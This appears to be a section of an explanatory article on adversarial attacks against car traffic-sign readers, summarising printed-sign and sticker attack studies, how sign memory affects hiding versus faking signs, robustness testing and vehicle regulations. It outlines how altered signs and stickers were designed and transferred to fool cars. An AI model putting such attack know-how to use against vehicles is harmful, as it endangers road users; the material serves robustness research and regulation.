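A sign reader in a production car has more chances to get a sign right because it sees the sign in many frames. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues, 2019), by engineers at the car electronics company Harman, was the first report of a successful attack on such a system with printed signs. The team knew nothing about the car's network, so they designed altered speed limit signs using their own networks. They showed about 1,500 candidates on a television screen, filmed them from different angles and classified the pictures with another network. About 100 designs fooled that network in more than 90% of the usable views, and the team printed some of these.

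A car then drove several laps of a test track at 30 to 70 km/h. About 40% of the printed signs fooled its sign reader on almost every lap. Some made the system freeze for about a minute, which the team also counted as a successful attack. The 40% applies only to signs that had already passed a demanding selection, and to one unnamed car. Still, the test shows that a secret network and a moving car were not enough protection in 2019.

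Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) found a much lower success rate in a broader test, reported in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They tested four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from leading brands in the United States. They reproduced three published sticker attacks meant to hide a sign from a detector, and designed the patterns using two public detectors. They tried the patterns on stop signs and 25 mph signs, using only signs that the car could read. This gave 30 test cases, each run three times.

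In 28 of the 30 cases, the car displayed the correct sign every time. In the other two, both with the same car model, the stickers hid the stop sign in all three runs. The attacks' success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for attacks transferred between research networks. The cars drove at 5 mph in bright sunshine, which gave them more time to detect the sign than they would have at road speed. The low rate doesn't show that the manufacturers had used adversarial training, since attacks designed on one network often fail on another.

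This may be partly because some cars store the signs they detect. Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four car models still treated the sign as present. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a detection for at most three seconds, but these cars kept it until they had passed the sign's position.

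Remembering detected signs makes a car harder to fool by hiding a sign and easier to fool with a fake one. Suppose that a car gets ten independent looks at a sign and remembers anything it detects. Stickers that hide a stop sign in 90% of looks must work all ten times, which happens in 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of approaches. A fake sign that the car detects in only 10% of looks succeeds in 65% of approaches. Real frames resemble one another, so the looks are not independent, but memory still makes hiding harder and faking easier. When Wang and colleagues recalculated published results to account for memory, the success rates of some hiding attacks fell from a reported 50% to 90%, approximately, to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker knew the network.

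Both sides of the break-even calculation change as a result. If a car misses an unaltered sign in one frame, a later frame can correct the mistake, so a small loss of clean accuracy may hardly matter. But a car that stores every detection could also store a false one, and a network with more clean errors would produce more false signs. The road tests covered only hidden signs, so they don't show which reading a car uses when it classifies the same sign first as "stop" and then as "speed limit 45".

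A vehicle could also catch an implausible speed limit by comparing it with a stored map. The tests by Wang and colleagues can't show how much that would help, because they put up their signs on the roof of a car park, where a map would have had no such signs to compare.

### Who sets the target?

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) has helped develop tests for traffic sign classifiers. Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues (2021) examined two networks trained on GTSRB in *Robustness testing of AI systems*. They define a network's *robustness score* as the share of correctly classified images that keep the right label under every tested change of a given kind, such as any rotation of up to 15 degrees.

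Both networks scored at least 93.9% for random noise, rotation and simple changes of colour or brightness. Under small changes to every pixel, the network with 97.4% clean accuracy still labelled about half the images correctly, while the one with 99.0% labelled almost none correctly. Scores were also very low for stickers. Combined changes were harder than single ones, with scores of 94.7% for shifting the image, 93.0% for resizing it and 85.5% for doing both. Closer inspection showed weaknesses in direct sunlight and very low light. Berghoff and colleagues call for compulsory test criteria but do not propose a pass mark.

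*Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility*, by Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues, proposes 50 requirements for auditing AI in vehicles. The work was a collaboration between the BSI, the car parts supplier ZF and a testing company. One requirement is that performance stay within an allowed worst-case error. The team tested this on a GTSRB classifier, with a minimum accuracy of 90%. The classifier failed both tests, reaching 79% in simulated heavy rain and 21% under PGD with a budget of 0.3.

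The 90% is only an example, and the real value is left to experts on each application. An auditor would also have to specify the attack in detail, because otherwise a developer could meet a fixed pass mark by choosing an easier test. A budget of 0.3 is very large if pixel values run from 0 to 1, and an ordinary network that still gets 21% right may have faced a weak attack.

None of the main rules for vehicles supplies such a number:

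| Rule | Status | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Binding in the EU for all new cars since July 2024 | Manufacturers must manage cybersecurity risks and test their countermeasures. It sets no minimum accuracy under attack. |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in December 2024, voluntary | Developers derive safety requirements for AI components and collect evidence that they meet them. They choose the target values themselves. |
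| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Adopted in 2024 | High-risk AI systems need an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including measures against adversarial examples. It gives no threshold. |

Alagarswamy and colleagues criticised Regulation 155 for not addressing AI specifically. The regulation's general duty to assess risks could still cover stickers on signs, but the manufacturer and the approval authority would have to agree on how much protection is enough.

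Article 15 of the EU AI Act is the most explicit about adversarial examples, but it does not apply directly to type-approved cars, because Article 2 exempts AI systems covered by vehicle type-approval law from most of the Act's duties. Other articles amend the type-approval regulations so that the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes detailed rules for AI safety components in vehicles. Article 15 can therefore affect a sign classifier only through those rules.

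For now, manufacturers largely set the target themselves. The safety standard ISO 26262 is a starting point, although it was not written for AI or deliberate attacks. It rates a hazard by how often people are exposed to it, how severe the injuries could be and how well the driver can control the situation. Exposure is similar to p in the break-even calculation, and severity and controllability help determine k. If a sign reader only displays the speed limit, the driver can ignore a wrong answer, and k may be close to 1. If the car brakes or accelerates on its own in response to the sign, k could be much higher, and robust training would be worth the lost accuracy at a far lower rate of attack.
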